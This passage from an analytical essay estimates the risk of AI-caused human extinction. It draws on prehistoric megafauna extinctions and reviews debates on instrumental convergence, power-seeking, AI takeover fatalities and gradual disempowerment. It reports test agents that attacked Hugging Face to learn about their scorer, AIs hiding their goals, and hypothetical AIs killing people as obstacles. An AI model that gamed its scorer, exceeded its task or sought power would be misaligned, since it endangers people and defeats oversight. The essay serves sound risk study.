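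EM-DAT's founders designed it to help agencies prepare for and respond to emergencies, and its rules suit that purpose, since a permanent entry for air pollution would not help anyone decide where to send aid. A forecaster errs by treating an event-based record as a total of all harm and concluding that whatever is missing must be small. Lacina and Gleditsch wanted researchers to pay more attention to deaths outside battle, and thought that demographers and epidemiologists could best measure them. Separate records can still use a common unit, such as the share of the population killed per year. A forecaster who wants the chance of losing 1 per cent of humanity within a decade can then use Steinhardt's list. One who wants to know how many people will die because of other people's projects can add the deaths that were not part of any distinct event.

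## What share of other species is lost when a far more capable one arrives?

Records of wars, famines and epidemics include no case of people facing an agent far more capable than themselves. Many other species have faced one, and a forecaster can count how many survived. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used such counts to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will drive people extinct. He focused on AGI that does this work better than people.

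According to the research he drew on, about half of megafauna (large animal) species died out after people reached the places where they lived. The share of genera lost was higher, at 67 per cent, because the lost genera had fewer species each than the surviving ones. He also projected that 16 per cent of today's mammal species would be extinct within a century. But when he combined the evidence from other species into one figure for the first 50 years of AGI, he got 6.7 per cent with one kind of average and 0.5 per cent with another.

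### How 50 per cent became 0.5 per cent

Freitas-Groff treated people as one of several species that are much more intelligent than the animals around them. As far as he knew, the other seven living species of great ape had never caused an extinction, so he divided the losses after people arrived by eight to get the average for a great ape. He also divided them by 450, his figure for the number of primate species. When he used genera instead of species, he divided by 4 for great apes and by 72 for primates.

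| Share lost | After people arrived | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He also considered introduced mammals, which bring new abilities to a place even if they are not especially clever. Using a study of island birds, he calculated that each new species of predatory mammal raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and that new plant-eaters did not raise it.

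He then adjusted for how fast an AGI might change the world. If it did so as slowly as the first people did, it would cause almost no extinctions in 50 years, so in that case he set the figures based on people to zero. If its effects depended on how much computing it did, the figures would apply in full, because in 50 years it could do as much computing as all human brains had done by the time of the extinctions. He gave the two possibilities equal weight, which halved every figure based on people.

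The choice of average matters even more. The ordinary average of the three percentages in the table's first row is 18.8 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 4 per cent, because a single very small number pulls it down a long way. To calculate it, we turn the percentages into odds of 1 to 1, 1 to 15 and 1 to 899, multiply the three, take the cube root and convert the result back to a percentage.

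Forecasters use the geometric mean to combine the judgements of people who know different things, but the three percentages in each row are one observation divided by three different numbers. Someone who is unsure which comparison fits AGI should take an average of the rates, weighting each by the chance that it is the right one. The 6.7 per cent is therefore a better summary than the 0.5 per cent. Neither figure is exact. In the detailed part of the study, Freitas-Groff gives 8.2 and 0.9 per cent for the same quantities, and he describes the whole exercise as rough.

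### Should the other apes count?

Dividing by eight assumes a one in eight chance that AGI will affect other species as people did, and a seven in eight chance that it will be as harmless as a gorilla. Dividing by 450 cuts the first chance to one in 450. These odds would be reasonable if we knew only that the newcomer was cleverer than most animals, but Freitas-Groff was asking about machines that surpass people, and gorillas, unlike people, never carried technology into every habitat on Earth. He suspected that his estimates were too low, because absolute intelligence should matter as well as relative intelligence.

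Carlsmith's example of the chimpanzees and the mice, which Freitas-Groff quotes, suggests that some discount is still justified. Anyone who thinks people became dangerous through culture or sheer numbers, and doubts that AGI would have an equivalent, should expect less harm from AGI than the human record suggests.

The number of ape species doesn't measure that doubt. In 2017 biologists classified the Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra as a separate species, which raised the number of great ape species from seven to eight. Under Freitas-Groff's method, this lowered the first figure for a great ape from 7.1 to 6.25 per cent, although it provided no new evidence about AI.

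He also counted only living species, to avoid including ones that existed briefly. This leaves out the extinct relatives most like us, some of which may have driven other species extinct. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that earlier human species helped to eliminate large animals in Africa and Eurasia, possibly including giant tortoises and some sabre-toothed cats.

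### Did people cause the prehistoric losses?

The 50 per cent figure includes every large species that disappeared after people arrived, so it overstates the human effect if some would have died out anyway. North America lost 37 genera of large mammals by the end of the last ice age, according to *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*, and until the 1960s researchers mostly blamed the warming climate. Radiocarbon dating then showed that people were on the continent at the time, and Paul Martin argued that hunters had killed the animals off.

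Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause of the large-animal extinctions worldwide and that climate had little influence. Their best argument is that the climate had swung between similar extremes for about a million years without wiping out large animals in particular. Elephants and their relatives lived in North America for some 16 million years and disappeared only about 10,000 years ago. The extinctions that climate did cause earlier in the ice ages included trees and molluscs.

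The losses also happened at different times in different places, as human arrival did. Most of Australia's large animals disappeared between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while losses in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar's losses came about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600 years ago. Where no earlier human species had lived, the well-dated losses always happened around or after the time modern humans arrived.

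Lake mud provides a further check because it preserves the spores of fungi that grow on dung. In parts of North America, these spores became scarce 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the Younger Dryas, a sudden cold period that some researchers blame for the extinctions. At one Australian site, they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable.

Most of the surviving species also declined. Bergman and colleagues, in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genomes of 139 living species to estimate their past population sizes. They found that 91 per cent had declined, and that human expansion explained the timing better than climate did. They estimate that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years. Bergman also co-authored the review by Svenning and colleagues, so the two papers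 are not fully independent.

Other researchers still favour climate as the explanation, at least in some places. Stewart and colleagues found in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* that the number of large animals in North America rose and fell with the climate, not with the number of people. They allow that a few hunters could have done great damage without becoming more numerous, for instance by killing the mammoths that kept the landscape open for other animals. But they note that horses and sabre-toothed cats declined well before mammoths did, which counts against the loss of mammoths as the cause for those two. Cardini (2025) points out in *Destructive by nature?* that Stewart's team and another led by Lemoine had recently studied the question with sophisticated models and reached opposite conclusions.

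The surviving evidence can make an extinction that people caused seem to predate their arrival. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated people hunting an animal to extinction, then drew 30 random dates each from the bones and the campsites that would have survived. The youngest dated bone was typically 58 years older than the true extinction, but the oldest dated campsite was typically 486 years younger than the true arrival, because the first settlers were few and left little behind. In more than half of the runs, the animal seemed to have died out before anyone arrived, although people had hunted it for five centuries. A gap of this kind in the real record is therefore weak evidence that people did not cause an extinction. The simulation assumes that hunting caused the extinction, so it cannot show that hunting caused real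 ones.

Two studies published in July 2026 disagree about how much the first Americans hunted large animals. Ben Potter, James Chatters and colleagues examined bones from 50 sites between Alaska and South America. According to Alaska Native News' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*, they concluded that giant plant-eaters such as mammoths and ground sloths had provided 83 to 88 per cent of people's food. These animals were rare in the landscape but dominated the remains at the campsites. In the other study, researchers at five American universities and institutes warn that stone tools found beside mammoth bones can also be a sign of scavenging, as Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026) reports. Scavenging would not necessarily have reduced the animals' numbers. But it is hard to see how scavengers could have found enough carcasses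 of such rare animals to live on across two continents.

The evidence that people were responsible is strongest in New Zealand and Madagascar, where the losses are recent, and weakest in Australia. Archaeologists there have found no site where people killed any of the extinct giants. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* dates the arrival of people to as early as 65,000 years ago and the loss of nearly 90 per cent of the large land species to about 46,000 years ago, so people and those species may have lived side by side for almost 20,000 years. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence for South America inconclusive.

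People were probably the main cause of the extinctions overall. As Cardini argues, they could have been decisive even if a changing climate had weakened the animals first, since most of the same species had survived earlier climate changes when people were absent. If a third of the lost species would have died out anyway, the share lost because of people would fall from 50 to about 33 per cent. That correction matters much less than the decision to divide by eight.

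### Which species died and which survived

Size was the best predictor of extinction. Svenning and colleagues list 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed at least a tonne, and only 11 survived to the year 1000. Very few mammals of 1 to 9 kilograms on the continents died out. Large animals usually have fewer young and take longer to grow up, so their herds cannot replace even moderate losses. Hunters who kill 5 per cent of the rabbits in an area each year will hardly affect their numbers, but the same rate could wipe out an elephant population.

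Location also mattered. Africa and southern Asia had moderate losses, the Americas lost far more, and Australia lost every land species that weighed 50 kilograms or more. The surviving giants include the elephants, the hippopotamus and the giraffe, all from Africa or southern Asia. One explanation is that African animals had become wary of humans through long exposure to hunting, while animals elsewhere first met people who were already skilled hunters.

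The extinction of giant tortoises suggests another explanation. The largest tortoises disappeared first in Africa, soon afterwards in Eurasia, much later in Australia and the Americas, and last on islands. Africa may therefore seem to have lost few species only because its most vulnerable ones died out before the count began. Diseases that had evolved alongside people may also have kept human numbers lower there.

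Smaller animals died out on islands too, though the largest species on each island were still the most likely to disappear. New Zealand lost its moas, flightless birds, the largest of which weighed more than a person. Woolly mammoths survived in northern Siberia, where few people lived, for thousands of years after they had disappeared from most of their range, so remoteness could delay an extinction without preventing it.

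### Why scarcity did not save the prey

The crews who ate Steller's sea cow kept killing the last ones because they did not depend on the species. Surovell's simulation shows the same effect. It starts with 100 people arriving among 100,000 animals, each about the size of an extinct American camel. The human population grows by 1 per cent a year towards a limit of 10,000, and each person kills 0.75 animals a year. The herd grows fastest at half its full size, when it can replace 3,500 animals a year. About 4,700 people kill that many, so once the human population passes that number, the herd can only shrink. It dies out 514 years after people arrive.

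The people in the simulation switch to other food as the herd shrinks, so their numbers keep rising and the herd has no chance to recover. Other predators can also have this effect. According to *The Functional Response of a Generalist Predator*, the numbers of a predator that eats several kinds of prey don't depend closely on the numbers of any one of them, and the predator may drive a rare species extinct.

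A predator's dependence on one kind of prey does not always protect that prey. *Bioenergetic trophic trade‐offs determine mass‐dependent extinction thresholds across the Cenozoic* (2026) raises the possibility that the largest predators of the past, which could catch only slow, giant animals, sometimes wiped out their local prey and then died out. Smaller predators with broader diets may have replaced them.

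Hunters with a broad diet do not always wipe out their prey, because those who concentrate on whatever is common leave rare species alone. *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers* reports that the people of the Sanak islands, off Alaska, ate nearly everything in the sea around them for several thousand years, yet every kind of animal in their archaeological remains still lives in those waters. By contrast, the simulated hunters in Surovell's model kill as many animals per person when 100 are left as when there were 100,000, which helps to explain why the prey died out in 99.1 per cent of the 10,000 versions he ran. Real hunters would struggle to find the last hundred, although they might still kill one that they met while hunting deer.

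Early Americans lived mainly on giant plant-eaters, but they were not specialists who would be expected to decline with their prey. Although they preferred mammoths, they hunted several giant species, and after those had gone they turned to whatever food each region offered, according to Discover Magazine's *Early Americans Got Nearly 98 Percent of Their Calories From Mammoths*.

### Which victims would people resemble?

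The base rate depends heavily on which of the victims people most resemble, and Freitas-Groff's list of comparisons does not settle that. The table combines his figures with those of Svenning and colleagues, recent extinction counts from the Red List, and Cooke and colleagues' estimate for birds. The last column applies his division by eight.

| Species that people might resemble | Share lost | Share divided by eight |
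|---|---|---|
| Mammals since 1500 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Birds since the Late Pleistocene, including undiscovered species | 12% | 1.5% |
| Mammals, projected over the next century | 16% | 2% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals after people arrived | 34% | 4% |
| Megafauna species after people arrived | 50% | 6% |
| Plant-eating mammals of a tonne or more | 81% | 10% |
| Australian land species of 50 kilograms or more | 100% | 12.5% |
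| Other human species of the last 100,000 years | 100% | 12.5% |

The low extinction rate for mammals since 1500 leaves out the species that had already disappeared and those that are still dying out. Most of the species it covers are small animals such as rodents and bats, which survived partly because they breed fast and can live in a hedge or a roof. A person needs far more food, water and space than a mouse does, so the average vertebrate is a poor stand-in for humans.

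People resemble the large mammals in body size and rate of breeding. Surovell took 1 per cent a year as a typical growth rate for people who live by foraging and tried rates of up to 3.5 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the camel. People would also have no experience of a more capable rival, just as the moas had no experience of hunters. But people differ from every species that died out in other ways. More than eight billion of them are spread across every continent, and they eat almost anything. They can also study a threat and change their behaviour within days, whereas ground sloths could adapt only over many generations. Half is therefore too high for people if numbers and quick learning would protect them against AI, but the fossil record cannot show whether they would.

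Other human species seem closer still, since they made tools, used fire and competed with modern humans for the same food. At least three kinds lived within the last 100,000 years: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia. All three are extinct, but modern humans did not necessarily cause each loss. In 2020 Pasquale Raia and colleagues estimated that the Neanderthals and two older human species lost much of their suitable climate shortly before they disappeared, and that competition with modern humans made things worse for the Neanderthals.

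Modern humans also absorbed some of these people. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa inherit roughly 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals interbred with modern humans. If absorption does not count as extinction, the rate for other human species falls well below 100 per cent. It falls further if the count includes older species that modern humans never met. If modern humans caused the loss of only the Neanderthals, out of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, the rate is 6 per cent. Neanderthals were also never numerous, and the gap in ability between them and modern humans was probably small, so they are a weak guide to what a far more capable rival would do to billions of people.

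### Reference class tennis

Critics of this kind of forecasting call it "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's comparison with one that suits it better. The wide range in the table strongly supports their criticism, and Freitas-Groff's other comparisons widen it further. Using known threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons as the comparison, he got an average extinction risk of 0.005 per cent over 50 years, less than a thousandth of the figure from other species. His overall estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

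Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, but that the spread of results still indicates a reasonable range. He adds that the exercise shows which comparison someone has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. He also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the case at hand. Yudkowsky has complained that people use such comparisons to end an argument, and Freitas-Groff replies that they should be used to start one.

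The evidence that base rates improve forecasts comes mainly from subjects with many similar cases, such as how long it takes to build a railway. The prehistoric extinctions involve hundreds of species but only one newcomer, our own species, which arrived in many places. They are good evidence about which animals die out when people arrive, but even a larger count of extinct species would provide very little evidence about what a different newcomer would do.

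The choice of which species to compare people with is less arbitrary than the charge of "reference class tennis" implies, because the record shows which traits went with survival. Someone who prefers the 1.4 per cent figure to the 50 per cent figure has to explain why people are more like bats than mammoths. Choosing by traits loses some of the simplicity that made counting attractive, because the forecaster then has to reason about causes.

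It also helps to separate two questions that Freitas-Groff's averages combine: how likely AGI is to remake the world as thoroughly as people did, and what share of species like us would survive if it did. Someone who answers 50 per cent to each gets a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who answers 10 per cent to the first and 95 per cent to the second gets 0.5 per cent, which is Freitas-Groff's lower summary figure. These two people can then argue about whether human control over how AI is built justifies the 10 per cent, and whether the size of the human population and people's ability to learn justify the 95 per cent.

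## Would a misaligned AI harm people as a side effect, as obstacles or as targets?

People wiped out most of the species in the previous section by eating them or by changing the places where they lived. Anyone who uses those losses to forecast what a misaligned AI would do to people assumes that it would treat them in a similar way. The usual case for that assumption has four premises:

1. The AI's goals differ from human goals.
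2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, such as land, energy and raw materials.
3. People depend on the same resources to stay alive.
4. The AI gives little or no weight to whether people live.

If all four premises are true and the AI is powerful enough to take what it wants, people die for the same reason the Xerces blue did when builders took its dunes. The AI does not have to hate anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls whether AI will hate humanity "the wrong question". But each premise faces a serious objection.

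### How different would the AI's goals be?

A small difference in goals would do no harm. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument that a misaligned AI would harm people only works if the AI cares far too little whether people lose control of their future, or wants something else so much that it would accept that loss to get it.

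Researchers have already built systems that learned the wrong goal. They rewarded one simulated agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They trained another to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, while language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, understand well what people mean. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, and it rejected the idea because its aim would be to save lives.

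That answer is good evidence that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would act, because a system that intended harm would have a reason to give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that misaligned systems may have incentives to hide their goals. His objection therefore doesn't settle how large the difference is, but it shows that people who expect a catastrophe have to argue that it is large.

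### Do most goals lead to seeking power?

In 2012 Nick Bostrom proposed the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

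Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The thesis supports a forecast of catastrophe only if it establishes that many AIs would seek so much power that people permanently lose control.

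In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically. They proved that when one choice leads to a wider set of possible futures than another, it is at least as good under most ways of assigning rewards to those futures. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and the three outcomes carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off earns the top reward in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

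Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and an agent that enters the network can never leave. If we add ten of these states to rooms A and B, the highest reward is in a harmless state in ten cases out of twelve, so by the same counting most agents would choose Dreamland. Either engineers can make AIs safe with Dreamland, or counting possible futures is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also found that very intelligent agents may prefer to keep their options open, but he argues that disempowering people could reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

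Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that they would. He asks what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals and treated them as random. Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if it could bring about everything the other allows and more. But many real choices do not have this form. For example, an agent might have to choose between ruling out one of four possible futures and making one of them more likely.

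| Choice | Chance of a good future if three of the four are good | Chance of a good future if only one of the four is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one future and leave the others equally likely | 100% | 33% |
| Raise one future to a 50% chance and leave the others at about 17% each | 83% | 50% |

We can't tell whether the veto or the boost gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, because an agent that is easy to satisfy should take the veto and one that is hard to satisfy should take the boost.

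The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent that chooses what it expects to best serve its goals would find that chance appealing, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a lot to try. He expects the thesis to predict much less about AIs in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of controlling everything.

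These results weaken the claim that almost any AI would seek power, but not the narrower claim that AIs with a realistic chance of taking over would. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and allows that their values might make them disinclined to seek power. Training could make them more or less so. Ngo et al. warn that developers who penalise power-seeking when they see it may end up rewarding systems that seek power discreetly, since gaining power often leads to results that people approve of.

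### Would the AI take what people need, and would it care?

An AI with wide ambitions could use almost anything. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described an industrial expansion that might boil the oceans or take living things apart for energy and materials. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect a less dramatic outcome, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities.

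Taking some of what people need would not be enough to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places under very different conditions, and some could adapt even after a severe disaster. In their view, an argument for extinction has to explain separately why people would fail to intervene and why no group would survive. Remote places protected other species mainly when people had no use for the land, as with the third or so of the world's land that is still wilderness. How well remote places would protect people therefore depends on whether the AI's industry would expand beyond the places people find worth using.

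The premise that the AI would give people little or no weight has the least direct support, because it concerns the preferences of a system that nobody has built. People train AIs on human writing and for human purposes, so a misaligned AI might still care a little about human survival, whereas the builders who destroyed a butterfly's habitat on the San Francisco dunes had learned nothing from the butterfly. Whether caring a little would be enough is a separate dispute.

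### People as obstacles

The main alternative to the indifference argument is that an AI would harm people because they could interfere with it. Rhinos cannot stop farmers from ploughing up their grassland, but people can switch AI systems off, retrain them or build rival ones. An AI that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to prevent this. Any harm it did would then be a way of removing an obstacle, and it would plan around human defences, whereas dam builders never had to plan for resistance from river snails.

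Whether an agent would do worse, the same or better without its victims can change over time. An AI that relied on people to run power stations and make computer chips would do worse without them. If robots later took over that work, people would be no use to it but could still shut it down, so it would do better without them. After a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control of the world against human wishes, people would no longer threaten it, and the main harm would be a side effect of whatever it built.

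An AI could remove people as an obstacle without killing them, for example by deceiving them, disarming them or winning them over. Tarsney adds that one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza together and each would happily accept any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But he thinks it plausible that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, as would be true of people and a misaligned AI.

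### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt asked how many people would die if misaligned AIs had seized effectively all power. He called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He gave three reasons why people might die, which the table matches to the categories of harm.

| Reason for the deaths | Category | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry destroys what people need | Side-effect harm | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
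| Killing people helps the AIs to take power or keep it | Removal of an obstacle | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| The AIs want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | Targeted attack | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Combining these, he put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent, and expected about half of the people then alive to die. Side effects account for about three-fifths of his extinction risk but matter less for the number of deaths. Industry kills about 30 per cent of people on average, and the struggle for power kills about 21 per cent once we allow for the cases in which industry has already killed everyone.

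His figure for industry is as low as it is because he thinks the AIs would probably have some slight motive to keep people alive. He does not expect that motive to be strong enough to prevent deaths during the struggle for power, when sparing people could put the takeover at risk. He also expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people while taking over, because it would be less confident of winning without mass killing. But an AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a time.

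### Would people fight back?

John Clark Levin, a technology researcher, replied that Greenblatt had underestimated resistance. Levin argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. He thought it unlikely that billions would die merely as a by-product, because the AI would have to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but too little to keep its factories from killing them.

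He also argued that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic down until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compared the outcomes to those of plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill between a third and a half of the passengers. He therefore expected either few deaths or something close to extinction.

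Overall, he forecast a 63 per cent chance that a superintelligent AI kills less than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living without any power, and only an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover did happen, he expected about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent.

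People have often done severe harm to other species and to other people without wiping them out. They reduced the number of large animals by more than 90 per cent, but many of those species still exist. The famines in China and Bengal killed millions but left most of the population alive. Levin could answer that neither comparison fits his case, because the animals could not organise against people and the rulers needed most of their subjects. That is a fair reply, but it leaves him without a historical case of a population resisting an agent that was far more capable and did not need it. Plane crashes are a poor substitute, because everyone on board suffers the same impact within seconds, whereas people are spread over every continent.

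Levin's point about resistance is stronger than his point about totals. In the Soviet famine, officials who had wanted only grain came to treat hungry peasants as enemies because the peasants hid food and tried to leave. An AI could come to treat people the same way if they tried to protect their farmland from its factories. But people can resist only if they notice the danger while they can still act, and Levin assumes that they would.

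### An extinction nobody intends

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman try to list every way AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all people, which they call omnicide. They sort these outcomes by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI. They give a story for each of the five categories but no probabilities.

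In the unintended story, robots become common assistants from 2027 and people befriend them. Some countries grant them legal rights, and by 2030 they are joining the workforce as legal persons. They soon produce and buy most goods and outnumber human voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, and some regions also let pollution rise until it poisons people but not machines. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power. A few turn to violence and the machines kill them "as pests". Most other people starve within a few years.

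Critch and Tsimerman chose this story for its lack of intent, but only the starvation is a side effect. The protesters are killed deliberately, as obstacles. Critch and Tsimerman still count the story as unintended because the protesters' deaths do not cause everyone else's. In their story of intentional killing by AI, the AIs win a war, make most of the survivors' lives pleasant, build an economy that no longer needs people, and then harvest all living things, including people, for building materials and fuel. These AIs harm people as a means to an end and show no sign of hating anyone.

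Knowing why an AI intends to kill people is therefore more useful to a forecaster than knowing that it does. In this taxonomy, an AI that wants people for their atoms and an AI that wants them dead are both intentional killers, but only the first might accept another source of atoms.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and fight. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose to companies that replaced them. Most people would lose their wages, and with them their influence over what companies produce.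 Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens.

They distinguish two outcomes. People might stay comfortable, living on shares or state payments, while the economy increasingly served ends unrelated to them. Or people might become unable to buy food and energy, which could lead to extinction. Both would be side effects of decisions by many separate companies and governments, much as the passenger pigeon died out because thousands of hunters each had to compete with the rest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

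The history of extraction regimes supports part of this argument. Rulers who had starved their subjects changed their policies partly because they needed living workers, and that protection would disappear if machines did the work. The rest of the argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, which this history does not establish.

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios treat technology as something that happens to society. He says that in them every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise for or against it. Just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money, the mere expectation of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before such AI exists. He calls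 a break of this kind a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that opposition deserves a larger place, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might use the state to protect their jobs and incomes. They reply that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion. Their reasons why resistance might fail are compatible with his reasons why it would make the outcome harder to predict. If people did resist, companies or AI systems would have to overcome them to carry on, so the harm would no longer be purely a side effect.

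### Where the comparison with other species breaks down

Unlike the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's comparison, people can influence what their possible rival is like. Developers can test an AI before release and discard it if they dislike the result. This is the biggest reason to expect an AI to treat people better than people treated mammoths, but testing helps only if it reveals the AI's real goals. Thorstad notes that even current systems are hard to interpret.

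People could also bargain with an AI, offering it computing power, legal rights or a promise not to interfere in return for its cooperation. Greenblatt thinks an impatient AI, one that cares much more about the near future than the distant one, would be more likely to accept such a deal and would have less reason to take over. His definition of a takeover excludes cases in which AIs gain their power through trades with people and largely keep their side of the bargain. Bargaining would help people most while they still had something the AI wanted and could not just take. Villagers in the Congo had rubber to sell, but Leopold's companies had enough soldiers to dictate the terms.

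The third difference is that AI learns from human text, which could help or harm people. A language model has read a great deal about why human lives matter, while the trappers who killed thylacines were taught mainly that the animals ate sheep. But people appear so often in the training material that an AI might develop preferences about them in particular, including harmful ones. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, but it contributes to his 4 per cent chance of extinction by AIs that want to kill people or remake them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about a hostile AI, the trouble begins when a system that learned to imitate people also acquires a human-like desire to survive. Indifference is a less natural assumption about an AI trained on human writing than about a farmer and a snail.

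### Evidence from current AI agents

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's scorer worked. The closest category for this attack is harm as a means. The agents bore the company no apparent ill will, but they hoped to learn something from its data, so it was not a bystander like the Xerces blue.

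The incident bears most directly on Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined in anyway. GPT-4o's sensible answer about the tumours is therefore less reassuring than it seemed, since a system can know the objection to a plan and still carry it out. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

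The attack does not establish that a more capable AI would accept human deaths to reach a goal. The agents harmed a company's security, and nobody's life depended on what they did. Their aim was also narrow and short-lived, unlike the open-ended ambitions in Greenblatt's scenarios. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training.

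## Would a little concern for the victims be enough to save them?

An AI that cared only slightly about people might still spare them if doing so took almost none of its resources. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who both fear an AI takeover, disagreed about this in 2023, and others have continued the debate. They disagreed partly about what an AI would want, which evidence from other species can't settle. They also disagreed about whether slight concern is enough in practice, and people's treatment of endangered species provides some evidence on that.

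### The price of sparing people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares considered an AI that was completely indifferent to people and had a use for more resources. It would burn plants and animals for fuel as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. People would also be a threat, because they could build another superintelligence. Soares thought killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this.

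Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had left out the quantities. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Very fast industrial growth would wreck the human habitat, but keeping the Earth livable might delay that growth by about a month. A very powerful AI could also guard against people with less than a trillionth of its resources. Sparing people would take so little that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI did it.

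The expansion of the universe helps explain why so little would be lost by a month's delay. Every year, some galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything that sets out from Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the yearly loss is about one part in five billion, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

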